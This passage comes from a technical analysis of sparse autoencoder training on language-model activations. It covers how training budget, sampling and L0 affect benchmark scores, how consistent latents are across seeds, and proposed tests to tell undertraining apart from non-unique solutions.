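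| Score (higher is better) | ReLU, 5 million | ReLU, 50 million | BatchTopK, 5 million | BatchTopK, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005* | +0.002* | +0.007* | +0.002 |
| Probing with 1 latent | +0.018* | +0.004 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098* | −0.030* | −0.032 | −0.055 |
| Automated interpretability | +0.020* | +0.006 | +0.032* | +0.003 |
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.007 | +0.003 | −0.055 | −0.034 |
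| Targeted probe perturbation | +0.001* | 0.000 | −0.023 | −0.018 |
| RAVEL | +0.016 | +0.005 | +0.024* | +0.009 |
| Unlearning | +0.009 | −0.008 | +0.060 | +0.047* |

Absorption happens when other latents take over part of a concept that one latent should represent. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. The unlearning test suppresses latents to remove the model's knowledge of one subject.

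More training data improved loss recovered for both types of SAE. Automated interpretability improved between 5 and 500 million tokens, with most of the gain coming by 50 million. Absorption worsened in ReLU SAEs trained on more data, and this was the largest consistent change. Spurious correlation removal did not change reliably at any budget.

The statistical tests could easily miss a real change in the BatchTopK averages, which cover only four configurations, compared with 12 for ReLU. Across the full set of 48 comparisons, two or three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the isolated results for RAVEL and unlearning could well be among them.

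The choice of activations mattered too. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. The activations it selected for the 5-million sample on Gemma had an average norm 29% higher than normal. Loss recovered was lower than with random sampling, but automated interpretability was higher in 79% of matched comparisons.

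L0 could explain part of the differences in both automated interpretability and loss recovered. With $k = 80$ and 16,384 latents on Gemma, the BatchTopK SAE trained on random samples had an L0 of 80 at 5 million tokens, while the one trained on farthest-point samples had an L0 of 51. Sparser SAEs in this study tended to score higher on automated interpretability and lower on loss recovered, regardless of the sampling method. A fair comparison would first recalibrate the thresholds to give both SAEs the same L0.

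### Does reconstruction really settle early?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reconstruction often approaches the 500-million-token reference with far fewer training tokens. They measure loss recovered relative to zero ablation, which makes small differences between good SAEs look negligible. The four BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma left an average of 1.7% of the loss unrecovered at 5 million tokens and 1.0% at 500 million, a reduction of more than 40%. Most of that reduction came by 50 million tokens, so reconstruction settled fairly early, but not by 5 million.

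Reconstruction is easy with many active latents, so the densest ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma (L0 between 914 and 1,400) give little evidence of how fast a sparse SAE learns. At the strongest sparsity penalty, where L0 was near 84, the unrecovered share was 4.4% after 5 million training tokens and 3.6% after 500 million.

On Pythia-160M, loss recovered did not show some of the improvement because L0 was falling at the same time. A BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents had a loss recovered of 0.961 at 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, while its L0 fell from 331 to 268. Both L0 values are far above the setting of $k = 80$, which suggests that the SAE's inference thresholds were also badly calibrated.

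### What limited the smallest runs

The 5-million runs are hard to interpret because the number of updates is unclear. If they used each activation only once, they stopped about halfway through the sparsity warm-up, when the ReLU penalty had reached 49% of its final strength.

The measured L0 values suggest that the 5-million-token run did not stop halfway through the sparsity warm-up. On Gemma, the ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and a sparsity coefficient of 0.06 had an L0 of 83 at 5 million tokens and 84 at 500 million. Halving the coefficient to 0.03 gave an L0 of 271 at 500 million tokens. If the shorter run had stopped halfway through the warm-up, its L0 should have been near 270 or higher.

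The penalty apparently reached full strength, so the training code probably either shortened the warm-up for the small runs or kept the number of updates fixed, as the paper states. Keeping it fixed would mean using each of the 5 million activations about 100 times.

If the small runs were short, their latents may have had too few updates to reach their final directions, and more passes over the same data might have helped. If the runs instead repeated the data 100 times, the low overlap reflects a lack of fresh text.

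In either case, the typical latent seems unlikely to have lacked examples. Even in the widest and sparsest BatchTopK setting, the average latent was active about 6,100 times in 5 million tokens. A latent 100 times rarer would get about 61 examples, enough to come close to its true direction in the simple model of learning from noisy examples. That model assumes that there is a single true direction and that the optimiser makes enough updates to reach it, and either assumption could be wrong here.

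A direct test would be to train one SAE for a single pass over 5 million activations, a second for 100 passes over the same activations, and a third for a single pass over 500 million activations. All three would need complete warm-ups and the same L0.

### Runs that differ only in seed or data order

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. In the *Margin* experiments on Pythia-70M, six runs per layer started from different seeds. As a control, two more had the same starting weights and saw the same activations in a different order. The reordering was slight because the code only shuffled activations within blocks of one million.

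The paper measures overlap between runs by building a table for each run of how strongly each latent at layer 3 affects each latent at layer 4, then reconstructing one run's table from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a table of zeros.

| Method of translating between runs | Different seeds | Different data order only |
|---|---|---|
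| One-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Each latent as a combination of up to 32 others | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Each entry in the table depends on a latent at both layers, so errors at the two layers compound. If matching preserved about 47% of the squared length at each layer, the score would be roughly 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.22. A score of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that 22% of latents matched.

Sharing the starting weights raised the matching score only to 0.35. Differences in data order alone therefore led many latents to learn different directions. All of these runs used a constant learning rate throughout, so some of the difference may come from weights that were still fluctuating. Decaying the learning rate in both runs before matching them would test this.

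Matching each latent to a combination of latents from another run, rather than to a single one, more than doubled the score between seeds. These combinations also beat random combinations of the same size on every pair of runs, so the improvement does not come only from the added flexibility. One run uses several latents to represent much of what another represents with a single latent.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a compatible account, finding that latents which change with the seed carry little of the reconstruction or of the signal that predicts the model's output. These latents also cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across runs. In the plane example, the SAEs would all learn the same plane, but each would represent it with a different set of three directions.

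### Undertraining, or no unique solution

Low overlap between seeds has two main explanations. The runs may still be converging on the same latents, or several sets of latents may be equally good.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the distinction precise. As the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it converge to the same latents if four conditions hold:

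- Both runs minimise the same objective.
- Error on the training sample approaches error on the full distribution.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- The best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

Undertraining means that the second or third condition has not yet been met. If there is no unique solution, the fourth condition fails, and more data will not produce full agreement. The theorem assumes a unique solution, so it can't be evidence that real activations have one.

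Overlap between runs grows with the training budget, which supports undertraining as an explanation, at least below 50 million tokens. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of latents found by nearly every seed was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens, so some latents may need very long runs. The nearly identical errors of the Pythia-70M runs and the way their latents recombine are evidence that several solutions exist.

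Brzozowski and Chung also favour the second explanation and argue that different seeds fall into different regions of equal loss. Aligned training, which ties each encoder direction more closely to its decoder direction, made TopK SAEs from different seeds more similar throughout training. If the SAE's freedom allows several solutions, removing some of that freedom should have this effect. But a method that learns faster could also produce higher overlap at a fixed training budget, so the result does not rule out undertraining. Their measure matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, so several latents can share one counterpart, and its values are not comparable with one-to-one match rates.

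Both explanations are probably partly right, with undertraining mattering more in short runs and for rare latents. Four tests would help separate them:

1. **Plot overlap between seeds against tokens.** Use at least three doublings, with L0 held at the target. If overlap keeps rising, the runs were undertrained. A plateau well below 100% points to several solutions.
2. **Continue two finished runs on the same new data.** If their errors are equal and each keeps its own latents for another doubling, they have probably settled on different solutions. If their latents move closer together, they had not finished.
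3. **Split the latents by firing frequency.** Undertraining should affect rare latents most. Low overlap among frequent latents is harder to explain that way.
4. **Try to rebuild unmatched latents from a few latents in the other run.** If this works much better than with random combinations, the runs have found the same subspace and divided it differently.

The second test is the most useful if you already have two SAEs, because it requires no new runs from scratch. The learning rate in this test should be high enough for latents to move, with a final decay before the comparison.

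### Which uses need the test

A second SAE with a different seed is worth training when the claim is about the latents themselves, such as that a model has a separate feature for some concept, that it has a certain number of features for a subject, or that a circuit runs from one named latent to another. If a latent has no strict match in the second run, the concept may still be real, but the evidence supports a group of directions rather than that particular latent. Both SAEs can train on the same stream of activations, as in a sweep.

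The test is also useful when a tool built on one SAE has to work with a new one. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm whenever latent 4,210 is active. After retraining, that number may belong to an unrelated latent, and there may be no close replacement. Matching finds the best candidate, but the candidate's threshold and error rate still need checking on labelled text.

A frozen SAE can be useful even if another training run would not reproduce its latents. Testing a latent directly gives better evidence that it detects a concept reliably or steers the model as intended than finding a similar latent in another run. Functional convergence at the target L0 is enough for running the language model on reconstructions, comparing MSE between methods and training probes on many latents, because these uses depend on the SAE's overall behaviour.
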